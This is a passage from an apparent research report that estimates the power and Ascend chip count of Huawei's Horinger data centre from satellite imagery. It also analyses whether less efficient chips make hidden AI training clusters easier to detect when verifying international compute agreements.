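A Google building in Omaha shows how well this can work. It has seven cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating water, and each has two fans 5.5 metres across. The model puts their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts of heat, or about 30 megawatts per tower. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to 211.7 megawatts at the industry's standard rates.

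Other types of equipment remove far less heat per unit. According to Epoch AI, the first 121 air-cooled chillers at SpaceX's Colossus 2 could support about 200 megawatts of computers, or 1.7 megawatts each. An analyst who mistakes one type for another can badly misjudge a site's power capacity. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because it had treated air-cooled condensers as evaporative towers.

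Even with the right type, the true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch had another estimate to compare with, the model came closer, giving between 77% and 118% of that estimate. But Epoch had tuned the model on those same cases, so it may do worse at new sites. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Horinger's 170 megawatts, that range would be about 120 to 240 megawatts.

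### Which buildings hold AI chips

Huawei's campus has three zones, West, South and North, and land clearing began in all three in October 2023. Their three-storey buildings are nearly identical, so the shells reveal little about what is inside. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, ruled out the North zone because it has so few cooling towers. One building there has three towers and several small chillers on its roof, and another has no visible cooling equipment. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as average data-centre equipment, so a hall full of them would need much more cooling than is visible on either building.

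The North zone might have been unfinished, but its cooling equipment had not changed for at least six months. Huawei probably did not use a hidden cooling system there, since it put dense rooftop equipment on its other buildings. Huawei's design for AI data centres, with racks of 50 to 132 kilowatts, also includes a cooling tower and a diesel generator. The North zone could still hold a small number of AI servers.

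That left two buildings in the West zone and two in the South. A finished building may stand empty, so Cottier and Bye looked for signs that the equipment was running, such as a plume of condensed water vapour above a cooling tower or coloured "ghosts" on the fans. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each colour, while a still one looks normal.

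In March 2026, Building 4 in the South zone still had a crane over it and, unlike Building 1, was giving off no vapour. By May the building was complete, cars were parked in front, and some of its fans showed coloured ghosts, a sign that they were moving. Epoch AI therefore counts it as working from May, though it could have started at any time after the March image. Moving fans also don't show much about how heavily the computers are being used.

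| Building | Zone | Working from | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | June 2025 | 42 | 19,000 |
| 4 | South | May 2026 | 45 | 22,000 |
| 5 | South | August 2026 | 83 | 40,000 |
| 2 | West | December 2026 (expected) | 46 | 23,000 |
| 6 | South | February 2028 (projected) | 135 | 37,000 |

The power and computing figures for each building come from the increases in Epoch's running totals. Building 5 has nearly twice the estimated power of Building 4 in the same zone, which is another reason not to infer a data centre's power from its exterior.

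### Why 286 megawatts becomes 170

The cooling model gives the four buildings in the West and South zones a total of 286 megawatts of IT power. The table lists only 216 for the same buildings. The difference is an allowance for empty racks. Epoch AI multiplies the capacity by the reported rack occupancy rate for the Horinger New Area, the district around the campus, which is about 76%:

286 × 0.76 ≈ 217 megawatts

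Taking away Building 2, which is not yet working, leaves about 170.

The occupancy rate is a district average, so Huawei's AI buildings may be fuller or emptier. If every rack in the three working buildings were in use, their IT power would be about 224 megawatts and their computing power 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. Satellite images are little help in estimating occupancy, because operators usually install cooling for a full building whether or not all the racks have arrived.

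The site's computers would draw about 100 to 140 megawatts on average if they ran at 60–80% of capacity, as is typical of large AI data centres. With all of them busy, and with Epoch's default allowance for cooling and other overheads, the three buildings would need up to 240 megawatts.

### From megawatts to chips

Nobody outside Huawei has published a count of the chips at Horinger. Cottier and Bye inferred the chip types from estimates of Huawei's sales over time, assuming that chips go into use four months after they are sold. On that basis, Building 1 has mostly Ascend 910Cs and some older 910Bs, and the other buildings have only 910Cs. The three working buildings hold an estimated 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs.

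They rate the 910C at about 0.76 H100-equivalents, close to the 0.79 implied by Huawei's CloudMatrix figures. (The 0.76 is unrelated to the 76% occupancy rate.) The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. At 81,000, the site could complete the example run of 10^26 FLOP in 36 days at 40% utilisation, or in 54 days at the 27% that a tuned mixture-of-experts model might reach on Ascends.

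As a check, Cottier and Bye compared the result with Huawei's total sales. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have about 11% of them. That share is plausible for one of the company's main sites, but 6% or 20% would be plausible too.

If all the 910Cs at Horinger were in CloudMatrix systems, they would fill about 270 systems, or 4,400 racks in total. About 445 reference racks would match the whole site's rated BF16 speed and draw 65 megawatts. On these figures, Huawei needed more than 100 extra megawatts of IT power, plus the cooling for it, to reach the same rated speed with Ascends.

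### Comparison with Colossus 2

Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger but only 5.6 times as much IT power. Cottier and Bye call it the world's largest AI data centre, which is true by computing power but not by IT power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with 1,037 megawatts of IT power compared with 946 for Colossus 2.

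The figures for Colossus 2 are firmer than those for Horinger because SpaceX disclosed both chip counts and power in a securities filing. The filing listed about 110,000 GB200 processors, followed by at least 330,000 of the newer GB300s. Epoch AI puts the power of all the servers at around 830 megawatts and adds 14% for switches and other equipment, for a total of 946 megawatts. Estimates based on the cooling equipment and the site's power supply are about 850 and 900 megawatts respectively, which agree with the filing to within about 10%.

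Colossus 2 has 2.5 times as much computing power per megawatt as Horinger. Each Nvidia processor at Colossus 2 has about 3.5 times the rated speed of the average Ascend at Horinger but uses 1.4 times as much power, including its share of the power used by other IT equipment.

| System or site | H100-equivalents per MW | Power ratio to Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 (reference rack) | 1,255 | 0.9 |
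| Colossus 2 | 1,175 | 1 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 557 | 2.1 |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 543 | 2.2 |
| Horinger, three working buildings | 476 | 2.5 |
| Horinger, Building 6 (projected) | 274 | 4.3 |

These ratios assume equal utilisation and effectively compare the chips' BF16 performance. Epoch counts 8-bit operations but uses integer (INT8) ratings for chips without FP8 hardware, so the 910C gets the same score as it would in BF16. For an FP8 run, Horinger would equal only about 40,000 H100s, and the ratio would rise from 2.5 to 4.9.

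### Does Horinger confirm the paper ratio?

The ratio of 2.5 is close to the 2.3 calculated from the specifications of CloudMatrix and the GB200 rack. But the satellite images have almost no influence on it. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing a site's IT power by the power each chip needs:

chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × overheads)

Computing power per megawatt is therefore just a chip's rated speed divided by its assumed power. If the cooling units at Horinger could support 20% more power than the model predicts, the site would have 204 megawatts, 136,000 chips and 97,000 H100-equivalents, which is still 476 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

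The roofs would look the same if each chip used 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment, instead of the 1.5 that Epoch's totals imply. If the cooling estimate is right, the site would then have only 94,000 chips, or 68,000 H100-equivalents, and the ratio to Colossus 2 would be almost 3.

The implied 1.5 kilowatts per chip is very near CloudMatrix's 1.46, so the site's ratio could hardly have differed much from the ratio calculated on paper. Part of the 1.5 figure is based on Nvidia hardware, because Epoch's standard method for other companies' servers multiplies the chip's power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the IT equipment, a factor it took from Nvidia's GB200 rack.

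A second Ascend site shows how much the result depends on such assumptions. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a campus, also in Inner Mongolia, whose chips may belong to ByteDance. The campus has an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents on 221 megawatts, or about 557 per megawatt, 17% more than Horinger. Epoch thinks the site uses 910Cs. Horinger's few 910Bs can't explain the gap, because Buildings 4 and 5 there have only 910Cs and reach only 484 per megawatt. Epoch probably used different figures for the chip's power at the two sites.

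The evidence from Horinger shows that Huawei has built and started up a site with well over 100 megawatts of IT power, very probably for AI. It doesn't properly test efficiency, which would require a chip count obtained independently of the power estimate, such as the one in SpaceX's filing.

### Why the 950DT building looks less efficient

Building 6, under construction in the South zone, will reportedly have room for 100,000 accelerators from the Ascend 950 series. Epoch AI assumes these will be 950DTs and applies the same occupancy rate to get 76,000 chips. They would add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts, or 274 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 484 in the two buildings that have only 910Cs.

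Most of the drop comes from the slower chip, since the 950DT counts as about 0.49 H100-equivalents and the 910C as 0.76. Measured in FP8, the 910C buildings would fall to about 242 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and Building 6 would be slightly ahead.

The rest comes from higher power per chip. Epoch's totals imply about 1.8 kilowatts for each 950DT and 1.55 for each 910C. The higher figure appears to come from Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD* specification, which lists about 100 kilowatts for a cabinet of 64 chips. Adding 14% for other IT equipment gives 1.78 kilowatts per chip, or 135 megawatts for 76,000 chips, which matches Epoch's increase.

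The lower estimate used earlier for the Atlas 950, in which each cabinet normally draws 69 kilowatts, would put Building 6 at 93 megawatts and about 400 H100-equivalents per megawatt, but another Huawei product suggests that this estimate is too low. Huawei's *Atlas 650E Server* holds eight 950DTs and has a maximum input of 14.5 kilowatts, or 1.8 per chip. At that rate, a cabinet's 64 chips would draw 116 kilowatts, even though the server uses a slower version of the 950DT than the cabinet does. Some of the server's power goes to its 30 fan modules, because it is air-cooled. If the fans used 15%, the rest would come to 99 kilowatts for 64 chips. The Atlas 950's power ratio for FP8 is therefore probably near the top of the 3.2 to 4.6 range.

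Building 6 could provide a better test than the existing buildings because its reported capacity of 100,000 chips was not estimated from its cooling. Once Huawei installs the cooling units, an analyst can compare them with that capacity. A full building would need about 178 megawatts of IT power if each cabinet draws 100 kilowatts, and 123 megawatts if each draws 69. The cooling model is usually off by about as much as the 1.45-fold difference between those totals, so even this test might not show which cabinet figure is right.

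### How openly Huawei built the site

Huawei made no attempt to hide Horinger. Work began with an official ceremony in 2023, and the first building started operating about 20 months later. In September 2026 the local government announced the completion filing for Building 2, which is how Epoch could tell that the building was finished but not yet in use. Huawei's own documents describe servers on the campus designed mainly for training and running large models. Epoch therefore knew where to look and what kind of equipment to expect, and it could buy new satellite images whenever it needed them.

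It also used the owner's identity to determine which chips to assume in the calculation. An observer who measured 170 megawatts of IT power at a site with an unknown owner could not tell whether it held Ascend chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s or Blackwell chips equivalent to about 200,000 H100s. An inspector checking a limit on computing power would need other evidence of the chip type, such as purchase records or a visit to the data hall.

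## Does the extra size make a hidden cluster easier to find?

The extra size makes a decisive difference only for a narrow range of training runs, from about 2 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, if the operator uses one site and finishes in 100 days. In that range, a cluster of Huawei's CloudMatrix systems stands out in satellite images, while a cluster of reference racks is hard to spot. Both clusters are hard to spot for smaller runs and visible for larger ones. These figures assume that satellites can reliably find sites of 10 megawatts or more. The evidence for that limit is thin, and an operator can stay below it by taking longer or using several sites.

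### Where the 10-megawatt limit comes from

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a classifier that picks out data centres in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the classifier found every site in its sample with a capacity above 10 megawatts. It missed all four smaller sites, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier's true limit could lie anywhere in that gap. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the figure comes from a single analysis. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have methods they don't publish. False alarms also make it harder to search a whole country. If a country had 50,000 large buildings and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have 500 false leads to check.

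Cooling equipment is a physical reason for a limit of roughly this size. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, arrays of cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt AI site fits in about 2,000 square metres, and towers are rare on buildings that small. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A 1-megawatt site can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. A 100-kilowatt cluster fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

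Other estimates of what satellites can show are less optimistic. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack clear visual signs. But that threshold was meant to select sites that are easy to study in public images, not to mark the smallest site an analyst could find.

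Neither figure accounts for an operator who is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal a site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s. But they cannot rule out hidden sites between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, so the practical limit for a hidden cluster could be several times higher than 10 megawatts.

### How much computing fits under 10 megawatts

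Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10 megawatts as equal to 10,000 H100-equivalents. This is a rounded figure even for H100s. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts of IT power would run about 7,800 H100s.

The amount of computing power that 10 megawatts can support depends on the chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, it would be about 4,800 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site and about 12,000 at that of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* lists 88,000 H100-equivalents on 82 megawatts, or 10,700 per 10 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 199,000 on 237 megawatts, or 8,400 per 10 megawatts, and projects that newer chips will raise that rate to 22,900 by the third quarter of 2028.

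If a verifier can find any site above 10 megawatts, the largest Ascend cluster that could stay hidden has about 40% of the computing power of the largest hidden Blackwell cluster. This is the main advantage less efficient chips give the verifier. An agreement that limits H100-equivalents would be easier to check if a developer used Ascends than if it used smuggled Blackwells.

### The runs for which the penalty matters

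The example run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days needs 23 megawatts on the reference system and 54 on CloudMatrix. Power is proportional to the size of the run, so the largest run that stays under 10 megawatts is

reference system: 10 ÷ 23.3 × 10^26 ≈ 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP

CloudMatrix: 10 ÷ 54.2 × 10^26 ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The next table repeats the calculation for other chips, using BF16 and 40% utilisation except where noted.

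| System | H100-equivalents on 10 MW | Largest run in 100 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 12,600 | 4.3 × 10^25 |
| H100, H800, H200 | 7,800 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 5,400 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| CloudMatrix 384, 27% utilisation | 5,400 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| A100 | 3,900 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| H20 | 1,800 | 6.3 × 10^24 |

The upper end of the range is always the power ratio times the lower end. For H100s the range is narrow, from 2.7 × 10^25 to 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP. For H20s the upper end is almost seven times the lower end. If the unrestricted developer trains in FP8 while the CloudMatrix user has to use BF16, the upper end doubles to 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

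Most limits that researchers have proposed for AI agreements fall outside the CloudMatrix range. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals to prohibit training runs above a fixed size. One sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need 2.3 megawatts on the reference system and 5.4 on CloudMatrix, both too little for reliable detection. A run of 10^27 would need 233 and 542 megawatts, both far more than reliable detection requires. CloudMatrix's extra power use could still expose a violator that went well beyond a 10^25 limit, for example with a run of 3 × 10^25.

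One of the proposals also prohibits clusters faster than 10^19 FLOP/s. A cluster at that limit in BF16 would draw 8 megawatts with reference racks and 19 with CloudMatrix, so the choice of chip would greatly affect enforcement.

Poor utilisation can widen the range considerably. Meituan's LongCat-2.0, trained on 50,000 domestic accelerators, took an estimated 10^25 FLOP and two to three million accelerator-days. Doing the same work in 100 days would take 20,000 to 30,000 accelerators. Each has about half the rated speed of an Ascend 910C, so at CloudMatrix's efficiency each would draw about 0.73 kilowatts. Together they would draw 15 to 22 megawatts, well over the limit. The reference system would need only 2.3 megawatts at 40% utilisation, or 2.8 at the 33% estimated for DeepSeek-V3. A hidden developer that trained as inefficiently as Meituan appears to have done would therefore reveal itself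 with a run that an unrestricted developer could complete unnoticed.

Uncertainty about the detection limit matters even more than utilisation. This table shows how the range moves at equal utilisation.

| Detection limit (IT power) | Origin of the figure | Runs over the limit on CloudMatrix only (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 MW | Largest site Clymer's classifier missed | 0.6 to 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 10 MW | Koopmanschap and Barten | 1.8 to 4.3 × 10^25 |
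| 50 MW | Lower bound used by the Federation of American Scientists | 0.9 to 2.1 × 10^26 |
| 100 MW | Rough upper bound for a concealed site | 1.8 to 4.3 × 10^26 |

The lowest and highest limits differ by a factor of about 30, while the two systems' power needs differ by a factor of only 2.3. If the limit for a well-hidden site is 100 megawatts, the example run could escape notice on either system. If "capacity" in Clymer's figures includes cooling and other overheads, a 10-megawatt site might have only 7 megawatts of IT power, and both the lowest and highest limits would fall by about 30%.

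In reality, detection becomes gradually more likely as sites grow. Suppose the chance of finding a site with P megawatts of IT power is

chance = P² ÷ (P² + 100)

which gives 10% at about 3 megawatts, 50% at 10 and 90% at 30. For a run of 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, near the middle of the range, using CloudMatrix instead of the reference system would raise the chance of detection from 30% to 70%. For a run of 10^25, it would rise from 5% to 23%, and for 10^26 from 84% to 97%. The penalty therefore has some effect outside the range, but much less than inside it. The formula is only an illustration, since nobody has published enough tests to fit a real curve.

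### Could a larger building look more ordinary?

A restricted cluster spreads its heat over more floor space, which might make it look less like an AI site. At three square metres per rack, the reference system produces about 48 kilowatts of heat per square metre of hall and CloudMatrix about 12. Large buildings with cooling towers are also much more common than small ones.

But the total heat is still larger. For a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the CloudMatrix cluster would need 16 megawatts, compared with 7 for the reference cluster. If both used air-cooled chillers like those at Colossus 2, each of which supports about 1.7 megawatts of computers, the CloudMatrix cluster would need ten chillers and the reference cluster four or five. An analyst who estimates cooling capacity, as Epoch AI does, would notice this difference whatever the size of the building.

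Sixteen megawatts would also be a lot of cooling for an ordinary large building. As a rule of thumb, an office needs around 100 watts of cooling per square metre, so an 18,500-square-metre office would need less than 2 megawatts. The CloudMatrix racks would take up only 1,400 square metres, so to make the cooling look normal, their operator would have to put them in a much larger building than they need.

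Low density is more of a problem for the verifier when the building is openly a data centre and the question is what it contains. At Horinger, analysts told the AI halls apart from the campus's North zone by the amount of cooling on the roofs. That difference shrinks if AI servers sit in half-empty halls or among ordinary servers. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers cited by the Federation of American Scientists, argued in 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for working out what a data centre contains, because they show little about the number and type of chips.

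### Could the operator take longer?

An operator can complete a larger run under the same power limit by training for longer. The largest run that fits under 10 megawatts is proportional to the number of days, so over 300 days it rises to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP on CloudMatrix and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP on the reference system. The example run of 10^26 FLOP would take 233 days on 10 megawatts of reference racks and 542 days on CloudMatrix. At 27% utilisation, the CloudMatrix run would take more than two years.

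Very long runs have a cost that grows with the speed of research. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about threefold a year as training methods improve. If so, an operator facing a long run can finish sooner by waiting for better methods and then starting a shorter one. If the run would take L years when started now, waiting a small fraction of a year, d, shortens it by about

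L × ln(3) × d

Waiting is worthwhile when this saving is larger than d, which happens when L is more than 1 ÷ ln(3) years, or about 0.91 years (330 days).

The 233-day run on reference racks is short enough to start immediately. The CloudMatrix operator would do better to wait about 160 days, by which time a model of equal capability would take 330 days to train. It would then finish on about day 495 instead of day 542, which is still more than twice as long as the unrestricted operator needs. This small gain would shrink further if an agreement also slowed research into better training methods or kept the hidden operator from learning about them.

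A longer run also gives the verifier more time to receive a tip or notice something odd. If a hidden site had a 20% chance of exposure each year, its chance of exposure would be 13% over a 233-day run and 28% over a 542-day run. Less efficient chips would therefore increase the risk of discovery even if the site never exceeded 10 megawatts. A patient state could realistically accept the slower run, but a state racing other developers would lose much of the benefit of hiding.

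### Could the operator use several sites?

Splitting a training run across sites is a serious problem for verification, according to Scher and Thiergart's report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Developers are learning to train one model across several data centres, partly by having the sites exchange results less often. A run that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could probably hide a site of that size. They add that a state determined to cheat could afford to split the run even if that made training 30% more expensive.

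Most of the 20 sites in this example would still be hard to find from above if they used Ascends instead of H100s. A site with 5,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 9 megawatts at CloudMatrix's efficiency, which is under the limit, or 10.5 at Horinger's, which is slightly over.

The penalty has a clearer effect if the operator uses as few sites as possible. For the example run, reference racks would need three sites below 10 megawatts each, and CloudMatrix would need six. If each site has a 20% chance of discovery, independent of the others, the chance that the verifier finds at least one is

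three sites: 1 − 0.8^3 = 49%

six sites: 1 − 0.8^6 = 74%

The same calculation for other chips, with a lower chance of discovery as an alternative, gives these results.

| System | IT power (MW) | Sites under 10 MW | At least one found, 5% each | At least one found, 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 23 | 3 | 14% | 49% |
| H100, H800, H200 | 37 | 4 | 19% | 59% |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 54 | 6 | 26% | 74% |
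| A100 | 75 | 8 | 34% | 83% |
| CloudMatrix 384, 27% utilisation | 81 | 9 | 37% | 87% |
| H20 | 159 | 16 | 56% | 97% |

If splitting the work across sites adds 30% to the computation, the reference system needs four sites and CloudMatrix needs eight. If each site independently has a 20% chance of being found, the chance of finding at least one rises to 59% for the reference system and 83% for CloudMatrix.

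The assumption that each site is found or missed independently favours the verifier. If the sites share a builder, a supplier or a management team, one informant might expose them all, and without an informant they may all stay hidden. Suppose half of each site's 20% risk of detection comes from an event that would expose every site at once. The chance of finding at least one is then 37% for three sites and 56% for six. If the sites could only be found all together, the chance would be 20% regardless of their number.

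Finding one site may also prove little. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* points out that an operator could keep each cluster below the size it has to report, then deny wrongdoing when inspectors find one. The agreement MIRI proposes deals with this partly by limiting connections between unmonitored clusters to 25 gigabits per second, which is slower than the links within AI clusters but faster than almost any internet connection outside data centres.

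At that speed, sending one copy of a model with 1.6 trillion 16-bit parameters would take about 17 minutes. Ordinary training exchanges data of this kind at every step, so the limit would make it impractically slow. Methods that exchange results only occasionally would be slowed much less. A run spread over six sites also has more connections for inspectors to discover than a run spread over three.

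Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifiers should focus on tracking chips and use searches for secret sites as a supplement. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the forecasters at the AI Futures Project think the United States and China could trace 98.5% of existing chips. In that case, the search for hidden sites would need to cover only the remaining 1.5%.

### How many ordinary sites use as much power?

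Electricity records offer a second way to search, because a data centre's load stays nearly flat while most commercial buildings use less power at night. But smelters, chemical plants, paper mills and many other sites also have flat loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. That is an average of 75 megawatts per mine, more than either cluster needs for the example run.

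Data centres are numerous. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that there were 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The first figure was probably an undercount, because it missed some company-owned and Chinese sites, and it predates much of the AI building boom. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) compiled a list of 9,946 data centres from public sources. Only 181 site records had firm evidence of equipment built or optimised for AI. The study leaves the rest unresolved, since a site may have AI chips without public evidence of them.

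The 2023 figures give a rough estimate of how much the extra size shortens a verifier's list of candidates. Using the middle of each range, the number of sites falls about 26-fold for a hundredfold increase in power. If the same trend holds above 10 megawatts, multiplying the minimum power by 2.3 cuts the number of data centres that meet it by about 45%. An inspector looking for a 54-megawatt site would therefore have a little over half as many to check as one looking for a 23-megawatt site, which saves effort but doesn't single out the cluster.

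Verifiers also may not get the records, because a utility has to cooperate, and a state may control its utilities or supply a site from its own generators. US naval reactors produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and Scher and Thiergart infer that a state could covertly provide power on this scale, though not easily. At that scale, the difference between 23 and 54 megawatts would hardly matter.

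Thermal images need no cooperation, but they also have trouble distinguishing an AI cluster from an ordinary site. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal satellite images, demonstrated its product with a picture of a bitcoin mining company's data centre in Rockdale, Texas, that shows heat from the cooling systems and substations. Heat can show that a site is running, which helps rule out empty buildings, but an AI cluster of similar power could look much the same.

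Combining methods helps more than improving any one of them. A building that looks ordinary in overhead images may still use an unusual amount of electricity, or the reverse. If images mistakenly flagged 2% of a country's large buildings and power records mistakenly flagged 5%, and the errors were unrelated, both would flag only 0.1%. A larger cluster is more likely to be flagged by both, so the extra size helps the verifier most when both sources are available.

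### Construction and staff

A verifier has several chances to notice a new site during construction, because a series of images can show the land being cleared, the shell of the building going up and the cooling units arriving. The Federation of American Scientists compared such images with company statements about sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis and found that the statements did not always match the activity at the sites. Substations can be harder to recognise in China, where, according to Epoch AI, they are often inside buildings.

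Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the sites it tracked take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach 1 gigawatt after construction starts. Hidden clusters would probably be far smaller, but even Horinger's first AI building, with an estimated 42 megawatts, took about 20 months. A verifier who buys new images every three months would see such a project six or seven times. A larger cluster has more equipment to see in each image and may take longer to build. An operator that uses an existing building avoids most of this exposure, but a suitable building is harder to find for a 54-megawatt cluster than for a 23-megawatt one, because few buildings have 54 megawatts of electrical capacity to spare.

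A larger cluster also needs more people. If its chips were equally reliable, a CloudMatrix cluster would give technicians about three times as many failures to repair as the reference cluster. Teams of specialists have spent months getting good utilisation from Ascends. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development or to chip design and manufacture, few enough that a verifier could follow where many of them work. They also expect interviews and whistleblower protections to be effective.

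These human sources don't depend on a visible building, so they may find clusters that satellites cannot. But they become less useful as sites shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a small site has fewer employees and leaves fewer public traces. The extra size from older or domestic chips helps the verifier use these sources even under 10 megawatts, because it adds staff and equipment deliveries.

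### Are less efficient clusters better known today?

Public data on Nvidia's chips suggests that size is not the main reason outsiders discover clusters. An H20 cluster needs over four times as much power as an H100 cluster for the same training run. Yet Epoch AI's *Coverage* estimates that in early 2025 its dataset of clusters included only about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China (the A800, H800 and H20), compared with 20–37% of all H100s.

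The comparison is imperfect. Epoch's dataset included 10–20% of China's total computing power, so the 2% may partly reflect sources that describe a cluster without naming its chips. Chinese companies also publish less about their data centres, and smaller clusters are harder to document anywhere. But the gap suggests that public knowledge of clusters has depended more on what operators disclose than on how much power their chips need.

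Epoch AI's newer work on satellite images also starts largely from disclosed information. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes Epoch's team searching building permits and other local documents as well as images. Epoch's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites by August 2026. Nearly all are far above 10 megawatts, and their operators had little reason to hide them. The list therefore can't show how often analysts would find a site without a permit or an announcement to guide them.

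## Do chip controls make hidden clusters easier or harder to find?

Chip controls make a hidden cluster in China easier to find in one way and harder in another. They restrict access to efficient chips, so a cluster built from less efficient ones needs more power and more racks. But they also encourage Chinese firms to make their own chips, which no foreign sales record, registry or location check covers. For a run of around 10^26 FLOP, the controls probably help inspectors little, because enough smuggled Blackwell chips have reached China to build the cluster without making it larger. A run ten times larger would need a large share of the suitable chips in the country, so the shortage created by the controls would be a serious obstacle.

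The table compares the ways a Chinese developer could get the chips for the example run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, at 40% utilisation in BF16. It assumes that smuggled and rented Blackwells are as efficient as those in the reference rack.

| Source of chips | Accelerators | IT power (MW) | Records outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 37,248 | 54 | None of the finished chips, some of their foreign parts |
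| Licensed H200 | 29,300 | 37 | Export licence, laboratory test, Nvidia's sales |
| Smuggled Blackwell | 11,592 | 23 | First sale, resellers, shipping papers |
| Rented Blackwell | 11,592 | 23, outside China | Provider's contracts, bills and ownership checks |

The most visible cluster has the fewest records, and the least visible ones have the most.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would match 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is therefore under 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, or 6% at the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei.

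Memory is the main limit. Before US controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and the smaller XMC have only just begun to produce HBM in volume.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
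|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, which CXMT could supply |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei did not design the 950PR for training. Excluding it leaves 750,000 chips suited to training, equal to about 500,000 H100s. Two-thirds of those chips depend on foreign memory. Epoch thinks that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, partly because Cambricon, Alibaba and other designers compete for the same supply.

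The example run needs about 4% of the 907,000 Ascend 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. A run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 372,000 chips, or 41%. At the 27% utilisation that a tuned mixture-of-experts model might reach, that run would need 61%. With the newer 950DT, which Epoch AI rates at 1 PFLOP/s in FP8, the same run would need about 289,000 chips at 40% utilisation, or 90% of that chip's estimated output for 2026. Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek all want these chips, so the state would have to leave its own leading developers with fewer than they need.

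An operator could be limited first by chip supply or by the risk of detection, depending on how many sites it uses. Satellites can reliably detect sites above roughly 10 megawatts, and a CloudMatrix site below that limit holds fewer than 7,000 chips. That is less than 1% of the 910Cs sold, so an operator expanding a single site would become detectable by satellite long before it ran short of chips. An operator with many small sites could run out of chips first. If it could secretly obtain a tenth of the 910Cs sold, it would have about 91,000, enough for a training run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Those chips would draw 132 megawatts and need 14 sites of under 10 megawatts each.

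### Can outsiders count Ascend chips?

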